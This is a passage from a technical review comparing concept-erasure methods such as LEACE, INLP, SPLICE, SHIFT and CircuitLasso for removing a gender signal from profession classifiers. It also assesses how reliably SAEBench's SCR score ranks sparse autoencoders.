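| LEACE (2023) | 79.3% → 77.3% | 0.198 → 0.084 | 0.867 → 0.392 |
| LEACE, classifier refitted (2023) | 79.3% → 78.1% | 0.198 → 0.158 | not reported |

R-LACE lowered the accuracy of a linear gender classifier from 99.3% to 52.5%, slightly below the 53.5% from always guessing the more common gender. After a single round of INLP, gender accuracy was still 99.0%. Removing about 100 directions with INLP gave a similar result to R-LACE but lowered profession accuracy by seven percentage points.

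The first LEACE row apparently keeps the original classifier's weights, and its gap falls by more than half. Refitting the classifier on the erased activations, as in the second row, brings back most of the gap. LEACE removes linear information about gender over the whole dataset, but it can leave differences between men and women in the same profession, which a refitted classifier can use. By contrast, retraining with SHIFT on the biased set didn't bring the bias back.

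Erasing gender doesn't reliably make a classifier fairer, either. Ravfogel and colleagues trained BERT to predict professions, then erased gender with R-LACE. Accuracy barely fell, from 85.12% to 85.09%, but the gap also barely changed, from 0.123 to 0.117. They conclude that the connection between the gap and how well gender can be predicted is "not clear cut".

None of these experiments used the biased set or an oracle probe, so they don't provide oracle-normalized scores. Gender also helps predict profession in their test data, because the data contain the natural correlation between the two. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from no longer using gender rather than from damage to the profession signal.

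An experiment in *Null It Out* varied the correlation between a tweet's sentiment, the intended signal, and its dialect, the signal to erase. African American English tweets made up between 50% and 80% of the "happy" class, and Standard American English tweets made up the same share of the "sad" class.

| African American English tweets in the "happy" class | Sentiment accuracy before INLP | After INLP |
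|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% |
| 60% | 78% | 74% |
| 70% | 81% | 66% |
| 80% | 84% | 67% |

The loss grew from 1 point to 17, even though 80% corresponds to a correlation of only 0.6. INLP trained its classifiers within single sentiment classes, so part of the loss may come from the large number of directions it removes.

### Recovering gender after linear erasure

Linear guardedness limits how much a predictor can reduce its loss, but not how accurate it can be. In the two-coordinate example at $r = 0.9$, a threshold at zero on $y - rz$ recovers profession. Since profession matches gender 95% of the time, the threshold also predicts gender with 95% accuracy, even though gender is perfectly guarded. A probe trained on gender labels with a convex loss wouldn't find this threshold, because the few large errors would cancel out the many small successes.

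A nonlinear classifier can do better still and recover gender perfectly, using a rule with several thresholds. This works because $y - rz$ has only four possible values, and each corresponds to one value of $z$. When $y - rz$ is $-1.9$ or $0.1$, $z$ is $+1$, and when it is $-0.1$ or $1.9$, $z$ is $-1$.

Nonlinear classifiers can also recover a concept from real data after linear erasure. After INLP on word embeddings, a linear classifier got gender right 49.3% of the time and a small neural network 85.0%. After R-LACE, two types of nonlinear classifier were still right more than 90% of the time. In the face experiments of *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, linear classifiers trained on LEACE-erased activations had an average AUROC of 0.54 to 0.55 on new images, and nonlinear ones 0.86 to 0.90.

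Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested INLP and four nonlinear erasers on *Bias in Bios*. On a BERT model trained to predict professions, nonlinear classifiers could still predict gender at least 14 percentage points better than chance after any of the five erasers was applied. The paper's own method, Obliviator, brought gender accuracy close to chance. It uses a series of small networks, each trained to reduce a measure of linear and nonlinear dependence on gender while preserving information about profession.

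The resulting loss of profession accuracy depended on the language model. With access to profession labels, Obliviator caused only a mild loss on a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a larger one on BERT and GPT-2. Akbari and colleagues take this as evidence that the trade-off comes from how a model represents the two signals, and not only from how they are related in the world. But the trade-off got worse when they made the erasure data more skewed, so confounding is still a problem for nonlinear erasure.

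Other erasure methods also have limits. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) makes a concept harder to recover by keeping fewer dimensions. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an eraser that is guaranteed to remove a concept completely, but it assumes that activations take finitely many values, and their distribution is hard to estimate from little data. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) derives a guarantee that holds when an encoder and decoder can reconstruct the activation from the concept and a code independent of that concept.

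Tests of erasure have improved along with the methods. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) trains separate concept probes within each task class, as well as a nonlinear probe. On several datasets, the nonlinear probe recovered less of the concept after one of the nonlinear erasers, but worst-group accuracy on the task was often lower.

### Preserving the intended signal

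Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second condition to LEACE: the covariance between the activations and the intended signal must stay the same. Their method is called SPLICE, or SPLINCE in later papers. In the two-coordinate example it outputs

$$\frac{y - rz}{1 - r^2}\,(1, r)$$

This is a magnified version of the quantity LEACE leaves. At $r = 0.9$ it is about five times as large, and any noise in the first coordinate would be magnified too. At $r = 1$ the method cannot be used.

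Holstege and colleagues prove that if two linear erasers remove the same directions, linear probes refitted without regularization make the same predictions after either one. Because magnifying a signal adds no information, SPLICE can help only if the probe keeps its old weights or if regularization penalizes large weights. In their experiment on *Bias in Bios*, they varied how strongly gender predicted whether someone was a professor, refitted a regularized probe, and tested it on data without the correlation. SPLICE had higher average and worst-group accuracy than LEACE, and its advantage grew as the correlation got stronger.

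Linear erasure does little harm when the concept is prominent and mostly unrelated to the task. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) used LEACE to remove the language or source of a text from document embeddings. This never reduced performance at matching sentences with their translations. LEACE seemed to work best when the concept lay along the direction in which the embeddings varied most.

### Erasing a concept inside a language model

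Erasing a concept at one layer may not stop a language model from using it, because later layers are nonlinear and may recover it. Belrose and colleagues therefore erased information about parts of speech, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, at every layer. They fitted the erasers in order, each on activations that the earlier erasers had changed. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the loss on ordinary text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. Spectral attribute removal, an earlier method that doesn't adjust for correlations between the entries of $x$, raised the loss to 3.24. Both methods stop linear classifiers from recovering the concept, so the larger increase from spectral attribute removal probably reflects damage to other information.

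Such damage can also lead to wrong conclusions about where a model uses a concept. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment from *Amnesic Probing* on BERT, INLP removed 360 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE removed 17 and had its largest effect at layer 11.

*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested narrower concepts in BERT by erasing negation, sentiment or entailment at one layer at a time. Random erasures matched for size of change had almost no effect on the paper's measure of removed information, while erasing the concepts had an effect that was generally larger in later layers. In 8 of 11 checks, erasing a concept affected the expected tasks and not others.

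Holstege and colleagues tested whether one can remove gender stereotypes from a Llama model without removing facts about gender. They gave it sentences about people in various occupations and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Each occupation had one score for how stereotypically male it is (high for plumbers) and another for how male it is by definition (high for waiters, low for waitresses). In the unedited Llama 3 8B, one extra point on the stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.98, and one extra point on the factual score multiplied them by 19.02. Editing the last layer changed these numbers as follows:

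| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype score | Factual score |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLICE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

A value of 1 would mean no effect, so both edits removed most of the stereotype. LEACE also removed much of the factual signal. It removed less of that signal in two Llama 2 models, where the factual effect fell from 15.71 to 12.14 and from 20.2 to 16.32. SPLICE increased the factual effect in both models, to 24.27 and 33.24, so it can exaggerate the signal it is meant to preserve. SPLICE also sometimes fails when applied to middle layers.

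## Do dictionary features remove a spurious signal better than linear erasure and simpler methods?

Methods for removing gender from a profession classifier use different information, so one method may score higher only because it had more information. Every method in this table uses the profession labels of the biased set. The columns show what else each method needs.

| Method | Human judgement | Gender labels | Biographies where gender and profession disagree |
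|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT, CircuitLasso | Yes, about latents | No | No |
| Concept bottleneck probing | Yes, about keywords | No | No |
| Deleting gendered words | Yes, about words | No | No |
| SCR, feature skyline | No | Yes | Yes |
| LEACE, INLP | No | Yes | Yes, or they remove profession too |
| Task-conditional LEACE, SPLICE | No | Yes, plus profession labels | Yes |
| Oracle probe | No | Only to balance the data | Yes, with profession labels |

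SHIFT needs only human judgement to pick the latents, whereas the SCR benchmark of Karvonen and colleagues uses a gender probe. Gender and profession labels are identical in the biased set, so a gender probe trained on it would be the same as the biased probe. The gender probe therefore has to be trained on biographies in which the two labels disagree. LEACE, a linear eraser, needs the same kind of data, so it can be compared fairly with SCR. SHIFT does not need this data.

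Using labels to pick latents is common outside SAEBench too. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) studies CLIP, a model that relates images to text. It zero-ablates every latent whose average activation is higher, by at least a set threshold, on images with the spurious attribute than on images without it. At each layer, it searches for the threshold over values between 0.000001 and 1.

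### Results on the profession task

The widest comparison on the biographies is in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, where Yin, Wei and colleagues introduce CircuitLasso. This method replaces SHIFT's search for influential latents with a regression. It averages the SAE latents at one layer over the tokens of each biography, which gives a vector $z$, and fits a classifier with weights $a$ on the biased set by minimizing

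$$\ell(y,\; a \cdot z) + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1$$

The penalty drives most weights to zero. A person then inspects the latents with the largest weights and sets the gendered ones to zero. Unlike SHIFT, CircuitLasso feeds the remaining latents to the classifier without turning them back into activations, so the SAE's reconstruction error can't pass gender information to the classifier.

The table gives percent accuracy on the balanced set. Each cell lists results for Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, in that order.

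| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (biased probe) | 61.9 / 69.6 / 70.8 | 87.4 / 79.5 / 78.2 | 24.4 / 4.1 / 23.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 / 90.1 / 94.7 | 60.1 / 50.2 / 50.0 | 67.7 / 86.8 / 91.5 |
| Linear probe on SAE latents | 84.0 / 90.5 / 95.0 | 58.0 / 51.5 / 50.5 | 70.0 / 87.5 / 91.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 / 72.8 / 77.1 | 54.0 / 51.6 / 52.8 | 76.0 / 43.7 / 67.9 |
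| CircuitLasso | 90.5 / 77.5 / 81.5 | 50.1 / 50.7 / 50.3 | 75.8 / 50.5 / 69.8 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 / 94.2 / 96.0 | 52.0 / 52.4 / 51.3 | 89.0 / 92.4 / 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 94.2 / 95.1 / 96.9 | 50.6 / 52.8 / 50.5 | 88.7 / 92.9 / 91.5 |
| Oracle probe | 93.0 / 95.1 / 95.7 | 49.4 / 50.2 / 50.0 | 91.4 / 91.7 / 90.5 |

The gender column in Yin and colleagues' results probably shows how often the classifier's output matches gender, as in the work of Marks and colleagues, although Yin and colleagues describe it as how well one can predict gender from the classifier's representation. The evidence is that, for the original probes, the profession and gender figures add up to between 149.0 and 149.3 on all three models, just under the maximum of 150 for a classifier's outputs.

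They publish no oracle-normalized scores, but the table is enough to compute them from average accuracy:

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck probing | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Linear probe on SAE latents | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| SHIFT | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| CircuitLasso | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.01 |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.05 |

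Without retraining, both dictionary methods do far worse than concept bottleneck probing (CBP) on the Gemma models, but the retrained versions are again the fairer comparison. CircuitLasso with retraining beats CBP by 10.9 points of profession accuracy on Pythia-70M, 5.0 on Gemma-2-2B and 2.2 on Gemma-2-9B. On Gemma-2-9B, both score 91.5% on the worst group, and SHIFT with retraining is slightly behind. The advantage of a dictionary over a word list shrinks as the model grows, at least on this task, where both are close to the oracle.

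CircuitLasso with retraining beats the oracle on two of the models, so the oracle isn't an upper bound in practice. Yin and colleagues do call it a "non-comparable upper bound", because it learns from balanced data.

CircuitLasso's lead over SHIFT is less certain than the table suggests. Marks and colleagues got 76.0% from SHIFT on Gemma-2-2B, a score of 0.30, while Yin and colleagues got 72.8%, a score of 0.13. That difference is about as large as the one between SHIFT and CircuitLasso. The SHIFT accuracies for Pythia are exactly those that Marks and colleagues published, even though Marks and colleagues ablated 55 latents and the CircuitLasso paper lists 49. CircuitLasso's classifier takes latents as input, and the table doesn't include its accuracy before the ablation, so part of its score may come from starting with a different classifier.

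CircuitLasso's clearest advantage is speed:

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents selected, SHIFT | 49 | 65 | 71 |
| Latents selected, CircuitLasso | 41 | 55 | 59 |
| Runtime, SHIFT | 258 s | 371 s | 908 s |
| Runtime, CircuitLasso | 37 s | 47 s | 107 s |
| Runtime with retraining, SHIFT | 356 s | 477 s | 1,056 s |
| Runtime with retraining, CircuitLasso | 62 s | 73 s | 125 s |

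These runtimes exclude the time a person spends inspecting latents. At a minute per latent, inspection would take around an hour either way, so the time saved matters mostly for larger models or repeated runs.

The comparison doesn't include a linear eraser. The "linear probe" also uses SAE latents, and Yin and colleagues say it too is trained with irrelevant latents set to zero, so it is hard to distinguish from CircuitLasso with retraining. Apart from the unedited probes, CBP is therefore the only method in the table that doesn't use a dictionary.

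### When the dictionary lacks the right latents

A dictionary can only remove what its latents capture. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) was an early attempt to improve what they capture. It used five biographies to retrieve 8 million tokens of similar text, then continued training the Pythia-70M SAEs on that text for one pass. Ablating latents of these specialized SAEs instead of the general ones raised profession accuracy from 88.5% to 90.2% and worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5%. The paper is known for this 12.5-point gain in worst-group accuracy, but the gain was only half a point after retraining the probe.

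The 12.5 points may not be due to the SAEs alone. Muhamed and colleagues chose latents using the gender labels of the balanced set and tried every budget from 1 to 200. But their figures for the general SAEs match those from SHIFT, where people chose the latents by hand. The feature skyline of Marks and colleagues, which also used gender labels but with a fixed budget, reached only 62.9% on the worst group with the general SAEs. So the two rows seem to differ in both the dictionary and how the latents were chosen.

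In a second, more informative experiment, Muhamed and colleagues cut the general SAEs down to an eighth of their latents, to imitate a dictionary that lacks relevant ones. After ablation, profession accuracy fell to 80.5%, gender accuracy rose to 68.2%, and retraining the probe didn't help. Further training of the small SAEs on the retrieved text brought profession accuracy back up to 89.6% and gender accuracy back down to 52.2%. The cut-down SAEs probably left much of the gender signal in the reconstruction error, where a retrained probe could still use it. LEACE doesn't have this weakness, because it uses the labels to compute which direction to remove.

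### SAE directions and LEACE on the same embeddings

Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, come closest to comparing SAEs with linear erasure directly. They edited document embeddings, which represent each text as one vector. Embeddings of the same content in two languages often lie far apart, so language or source acts as a spurious signal in searches for related documents.

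Their SAE method doesn't use labels. It groups the embeddings into clusters, picks the 32 latents whose activity depends most on the cluster, and measures each embedding along those latents' directions. LEACE then treats these 32 measurements as the concept to erase. For comparison, they ran LEACE with the true language or source labels.

The table shows results for Swiss legal texts in German, French and Italian, and for descriptions of US Supreme Court cases from three sources. The first two numbers in each cell are the AUROCs of a new linear probe and a new nonlinear probe trained to predict language or source, where 0.5 is chance. The third is the share of searches with the matching document in the first ten results.

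| Edit | Swiss legal texts | Supreme Court cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 / 0.999 / 0.492 | 0.999 / 0.999 / 0.626 |
| LEACE with true labels | 0.577 / 0.923 / 0.969 | 0.615 / 0.880 / 0.800 |
| LEACE on 32 SAE directions | 0.616 / 0.838 / 0.914 | 0.727 / 0.797 / 0.774 |
| LEACE on 32 random SAE directions | 0.630 / 0.842 / 0.909 | 0.742 / 0.814 / 0.772 |
| Removing the 32 SAE directions themselves | 0.998 / 0.999 / 0.894 | 0.995 / 0.996 / 0.746 |
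| Removing main directions of variation, same size of edit | 0.600 / 0.817 / 0.882 | 0.677 / 0.756 / 0.774 |

LEACE with true labels hid the signal better from linear probes and gave better search results than the SAE method. The same was true on the other corpora where Kiepura and colleagues ran both tests. The SAE method's lack of labels doesn't explain the difference, because picking its latents with the true labels improved the linear AUROC by at most 0.005. Random latents did almost as well, so with a budget of 32 it hardly mattered which ones LEACE received.

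Nonlinear probes recovered less of the spurious signal after the SAE edit than after LEACE with true labels, but the SAE edit removes 32 dimensions and LEACE with three classes removes two. Both linear and nonlinear probes recovered even less than after the SAE edit when an edit of the same overall size removed the embeddings' main directions of variation. Search results after this edit were worse than after the SAE edit on three corpora, about the same on two, and better on one set of Supreme Court embeddings from a different model. The SAE's directions therefore offer no consistent advantage over a large edit that needs no dictionary.

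The row for removing the SAE directions themselves says something about zero-ablation, which Kiepura and colleagues did not test. Zero-ablating a set of latents $L$ gives

$$x' = x - \sum_{i \in L} f_i\,v_i$$

Let $Q$ be the projection that deletes everything along the directions $v_i$. Since $Q v_i = 0$ for each of them,

$$Q x' = Q x$$

Zero-ablation thus leaves the rest of the embedding unchanged. On the Swiss texts, a linear probe given only $Qx$ still identified the language with an AUROC of 0.998, so zero-ablating the same 32 latents could not have brought a newly trained probe below that. LEACE succeeds with the same latents because it also removes anything in other directions that is correlated with them.

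Yet removing those directions raised search accuracy from 49.2% to 89.4%. Language remained easy to recover, but it no longer dominated the similarity between documents. Similarly, ablating gender latents in the biographies may stop a fixed probe from relying on gender, while a new probe trained on gender labels can still find it. In that case, ablation would be enough to correct a classifier but would not hide gender from anyone with access to the activations.

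These results don't settle how the methods compare on the biographies, because Kiepura and colleagues did not examine cases where the spurious signal is correlated with the content to be kept, which is when linear erasure damages the intended signal.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) uses a dictionary of named concepts instead of an SAE. It compares three ways of erasing concepts from image embeddings: LEACE; a projection that tries to leave the other concepts' values unchanged; and a method that writes each embedding as a sparse sum of concept vectors and sets one coefficient to zero. It aims to find which concepts explain a model's behaviour, so it has no biased probe to correct.

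### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these papers reports an oracle-normalized score for LEACE, INLP or removing the difference in means. The tests of linear erasers on the natural mix of professions don't report one either. In one such test, by Holstege and colleagues on all 28 professions, LEACE reduced the gap between men and women from 14.2 to 12.1 points, while accuracy fell from 81.3% to 81.1%.

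A direct test would use the same model, layer, biased probe and oracle probe for every edit. SCR and the linear erasers would receive the same gender-labeled biographies, and SHIFT would receive none. For each edit, experimenters would report the score with the biased probe's weights unchanged, the score after retraining that probe on the biased set, worst-group accuracy, and the accuracy of a new gender probe. They would then repeat the test with progressively fewer gender labels, and with stronger correlation between gender and profession in the labeled data. SHIFT should overtake LEACE at some point, and finding that point would be more useful than a single ranking.

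With plenty of balanced data, LEACE should do well. Write $\mu_{FN}$ for the average activation of female nurses after the edit, $\mu_{MP}$ for male professors, and so on. LEACE fitted on balanced data makes the average for women equal the average for men:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_{FN} + \mu_{FP}) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_{MN} + \mu_{MP})$$

Rearranging gives

$$\mu_{FN} - \mu_{MP} = \mu_{MN} - \mu_{FP}$$

The left side is the difference between the two classes in the biased set. The right side is the difference between male nurses and female professors, whom the biased set excludes. A classifier that compares class averages would therefore learn the same direction from the biased set as from the people it excludes. Logistic regression also depends on how the activations vary around their averages, so it may still pick up some bias. Even so, retraining after applying such an eraser should recover much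 of the gap.

However, anyone who has balanced data with profession labels can train the oracle probe directly. Linear erasure is more useful when one eraser can be reused for many classifiers, or when the gender labels are for people in other professions. For example, one could fit LEACE on journalists, of whom roughly half are women, and apply it to nurses and professors. If gender lies along similar directions in all three professions, this would work without any examples of male nurses. The experiment should include this case because it is the most realistic way for a linear eraser to compete with SHIFT.

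### Detecting, steering and suppressing known concepts

In related tasks where the researcher names the concept in advance, SAEs have often done worse than simple methods. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) reviews two large evaluations. In the first, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) put together 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They trained one classifier on Gemma-2-9B's activations and another on the latents of an SAE for that model. The SAE classifier did not do better, even with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. Peng and colleagues point out that an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations. A sparse dictionary could still have helped a classifier learn from few examples, but it did not in these tasks.

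The second evaluation, AxBench (Wu et al., 2025), covers 500 concepts. Four simpler methods, including logistic regression and asking a language model, detect concepts in text better than the SAE. For steering, or making a model bring a concept into its answers, prompting and fine-tuning both work better than turning up an SAE latent.

The AxBench result partly reflects how Wu and colleagues chose the latents. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched latents to user tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches. On several of these sites, steering came close to LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, but stayed below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned each latent's strength separately, while Wu and colleagues had used one strength for all, and the tags were simpler than the original concepts. Prompting also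 improved with the simpler tags, but the gap in how well the answers included the concept mostly closed. This suggests that labels help considerably in finding latents whose effects match their descriptions.

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) tested removing a concept, rather than adding one as steering does, in the last layer of Gemma-2-2B. They used five datasets of reviews, news and other short texts. They suppressed one class, such as positive reviews, and scored the edit as the accuracy lost on that class minus the average accuracy lost on the others. A high score means that the edit greatly reduced accuracy on the target class and had little effect on the rest.

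Setting latents to zero was the worst of five methods in 36 of 40 measurements on SAEs. On film reviews, with one of the larger SAEs, it scored 0.002, while zeroing entries of the activation vector scored 0.023. Fereidouni and colleagues propose a method that does better. It multiplies each activation by one minus the probability that a value of that size comes from the target class, so it suppresses values typical of that class strongly and ambiguous ones only slightly. This method scored 0.596 with the same SAE and 0.377 on the original activations, and it scored higher on SAEs than on the original activations in 36 of 40 comparisons. The published version (2026) adds a DeepSeek-R1 model and again finds that partial suppression is more precise on SAEs.

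This is the best evidence here that a dictionary allows more precise edits when labels exist. It also raises a concern about SHIFT and SCR, which both set latents to zero. The concern is weaker than the results alone would imply, because Fereidouni and colleagues appear to have chosen which latents to zero by how active they were on the target class, which also selects latents that are active on every class. SCR avoids those latents by using the difference between groups, and SHIFT avoids them by having a person read what each latent responds to. Nobody seems to have tried partial suppression on the biographies, although it would be easy to add to SCR.

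### Finding signals that nobody has labeled

Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results all concern known concepts, and that SAEs are most useful for discovering unknown ones. Linear erasure requires a named concept and labeled examples of it, while a dictionary provides a list of candidate concepts. Peng and colleagues cite work that used SAEs to find what makes people click on headlines, and suggest looking for spurious correlations in medical prediction models the same way.

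Yin and colleagues found a correlation that few people would have thought to label. They trained a classifier on GPT-2 activations to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 8,551 examples from linguistics publications. When they traced which latents predict one another, they found that a latent for words ending in "-self" was linked to one for hunger and thirst. They suspect that these words often occur together in the example sentences, as in "He said that himself was hungry." They didn't ablate the hunger latent to see whether the classifier improved.

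Finding a spurious signal doesn't always require a dictionary, though. On the Swiss legal texts, the clusters that Kiepura and colleagues found matched the three languages so closely that LEACE performed exactly as well with cluster labels as with true labels. This worked because language was the largest difference between the embeddings. With a different embedding model, the clusters of Supreme Court texts were almost unrelated to the texts' source, and a linear probe still identified the source with an AUROC of 0.950 after the edit.

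If we clustered the biased set of biographies, the two most obvious clusters might be male professors and female nurses, and erasing the difference between them would remove profession along with gender. SHIFT avoids this because a person can see that "husband" and "triage" belong to different concepts even if they always occur together. A person could also see this in a list of words, which is why CBP and word deletion work here too.

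A fair test of discovery would give people a biased classifier without telling them what is wrong with it. Some would inspect SAE latents, and others would inspect the words with the largest weights in a word-count classifier trained on the same data. The spurious signal should be something a short list of words can't capture, such as the tone of a review. Otherwise the second group would probably find it just as quickly.

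## Do the scores rank feature dictionaries correctly?

SCR is mainly a way to compare SAEs, so it is useful only if better SAEs get higher scores. Karvonen and colleagues assumed this when they drew conclusions about SAE design. For SAEBench, they trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and of Pythia-160M. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents. The average number of latents active on a token, called L0, ranged from 20 to about 1,000.

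Matryoshka SAEs did much better on SCR than the other types. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct each activation from all its latents and also from smaller nested sets, such as the first 2,048, so general concepts tend to end up in the first latents and specific ones in the later latents. On Gemma, with L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of eight tests, including SCR and TPP, even though they reconstructed activations slightly less accurately than some other types. Karvonen and colleagues put the Matryoshka SAEs' lead on SCR at 30 to 40%. The lead didn't appear on Pythia-160M, perhaps because a small model represents professions too weakly for the test to work well.

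Size mattered too. With 20 latents ablated, most types scored lower on SCR the more latents they had, while Matryoshka SAEs generally scored higher.

### Splitting, absorption and the ablation budget

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that most larger SAEs did worse because of feature splitting, in which several specific latents replace a general one. Instead of one latent for female-related words, a larger SAE might have separate latents for "she", "her", "Mrs" and "actress". Ablating 20 latents would then remove less of the gender signal.

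Feature absorption has a similar effect. It can occur when one concept implies another, as "actress" implies "female". An SAE needs fewer active latents if its "female" latent stays off for the word "actress" and the "actress" latent carries both meanings. Ablating the "female" latent then leaves gender information in place wherever "actress" occurs. Absorption got worse with size in every type of SAE except Matryoshka, where it barely changed.

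A simpler explanation is that 20 latents are a smaller share of a larger SAE. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents at budgets from 5 to 500. Most types still did worse at the larger size, although ReLU SAEs improved. But each comparison used the same budget for both sizes, so the larger SAE always lost a smaller share of its latents. A stricter test would compare 20 latents in one SAE with 80 in an SAE four times as large.

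Chanin published scores that allow this comparison for two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma models. The last column gives the smallest difference between two single runs that is unlikely to be due to chance, based on the spread of five runs on the larger SAE.

| Latents ablated | SCR, 16,000 latents | SCR, 65,000 latents | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
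| 5 | 0.215 | 0.114 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.287 | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| 20 | 0.363 | 0.263 | 0.031 |
| 50 | 0.410 | 0.349 | 0.063 |
| 100 | 0.347 | 0.364 | 0.063 |
| 500 | 0.302 | 0.351 | 0.086 |

The larger SAE scores far lower than the smaller one when we ablate only a few latents, but it catches up by 100 latents. If we ablate the same share of each SAE, the larger one scores higher, with 0.263 for 20 latents compared with 0.215 for 5 latents in the smaller one. This compares only two SAEs, which may also differ in L0.

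A fixed number of latents makes sense for SHIFT, where a person has to inspect each one. But a larger SAE may separate gender and profession using more latents, so a low score at 20 latents doesn't show that it mixes them more than a smaller one does.

### How much a score changes when one repeats the test

The figures in the table come from Chanin's audit of the SAEBench tests, published in May 2026. Chanin co-authored SAEBench and worked on its absorption test. The audit begins by running each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, so any difference in score is noise.

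If one run has a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. Since $s$ is itself an estimate from five runs, Chanin uses a $t$-distribution with four degrees of freedom to get the smallest difference that is reliable at the 95% level:

$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

On the larger Gemma SAE, SCR's standard deviation was 0.008 with 10 latents and 0.022 with 500. It was mostly 3 to 6% of the score. If each of two SAEs is run once, their scores therefore have to differ by 0.031 with 10 latents, or 0.086 with 500, before the difference is meaningful. With five seeds per SAE, the threshold falls to about 1.5 standard deviations, or 0.012 with 10 latents.

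The noise at 500 latents was much larger on some other SAEs, at 12% of the score on the smaller Gemma SAE and 27% on one for GPT-2 small. TPP was far noisier at small budgets, at 39% with 10 latents. The most stable test was sae-probes, a 113-task version of sparse probing, which trains a classifier on the few latents that best match a concept. Its accuracy varied by only about 0.2%.

The threshold assumes that each SAE gets its own seed. If two SAEs share a seed and saved activations, they also share the probes and test texts, so some of the noise should cancel out. The comparison would then be more precise for those probes and texts, but the order of the SAEs might still change with different ones.

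Noise of this size can't explain the lead of Matryoshka SAEs. A 30% lead over a score of 0.26 would be about 0.08, above the threshold of 0.031 at 20 latents. However, researchers often use these tests to measure much smaller differences. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested sets each training step used, with three training seeds per variant. At 10 latents, the variant accounted for 9% of the variation in SCR, the training seed for 45%, and changes between checkpoints of the same run for 46%. A different variant scored best on each of the three seeds, though this would happen 38% of the time if the best variant were random.

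Chanin counts the 45% as noise, but some of it may reflect real differences between the SAEs. Paulo and Belrose, whom the audit cites, found that SAEs trained with different seeds share only about 30% of their features, so one run may have learned better latents for gender than another. In that case, SCR would be a poor guide to which variant is best, but it could still score individual SAEs correctly.

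### Scores during training

Chanin also expects a good test to give higher scores as an SAE trains. The audit follows two Matryoshka SAEs and two BatchTopK SAEs, which keep only the largest activations in each batch, through 1.5 billion tokens of training on Gemma-2-2B. The trend lines leave out the first 100 million tokens.

With 10 latents ablated, SCR fell on both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens, or 0.09 and 0.05 over the remaining 1.4 billion tokens. With 50 or more latents ablated, SCR fell on all four SAEs. TPP rose on all four with 10 latents or fewer and fell on all four with 50 or more. Reconstruction and sparse probing improved throughout.

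In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues reported that SCR rises with training. They measured it at the start of training and at four later points, the last two at about 62 million and 200 million tokens. On average, SAEs reached 85% of their final SCR score within the first 20 million tokens, a stage that Chanin's trend lines exclude. The two studies therefore cover mostly different stages of training. Together they suggest that SCR rises quickly at first and then, for some SAEs, slowly declines.

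Some disagreement may remain, because Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs for 500 million tokens in SAEBench and found that scores on many tests still improved slowly after the first 50 million. But these were TopK and ReLU SAEs, so the type of SAE could explain the difference.

The decline at 500 latents shows that a partly trained SAE can score higher on SCR than the same SAE after more training. Chanin concludes from this decline that SCR would make an untrained SAE look better than a trained one, but the trend lines can't show this because they leave out the untrained SAE.

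A decline in the score may be correct, because the SAE may have become worse at separating concepts. On the SAEBench website, Karvonen and colleagues note that feature absorption increases with training time, which would make gender harder to remove with a few latents. The results with 10 or 20 latents fit this explanation, since SCR fell on the BatchTopK SAEs but rose slightly on one of the Matryoshka SAEs, which are less prone to absorption. Checking whether such a score is right requires SAEs whose quality is known.

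### Synthetic data with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, therefore generate artificial activations from features they choose themselves. Their standard data set has 16,384 features. Each has a random direction $d_i$ in a space of 768 dimensions, and an activation is

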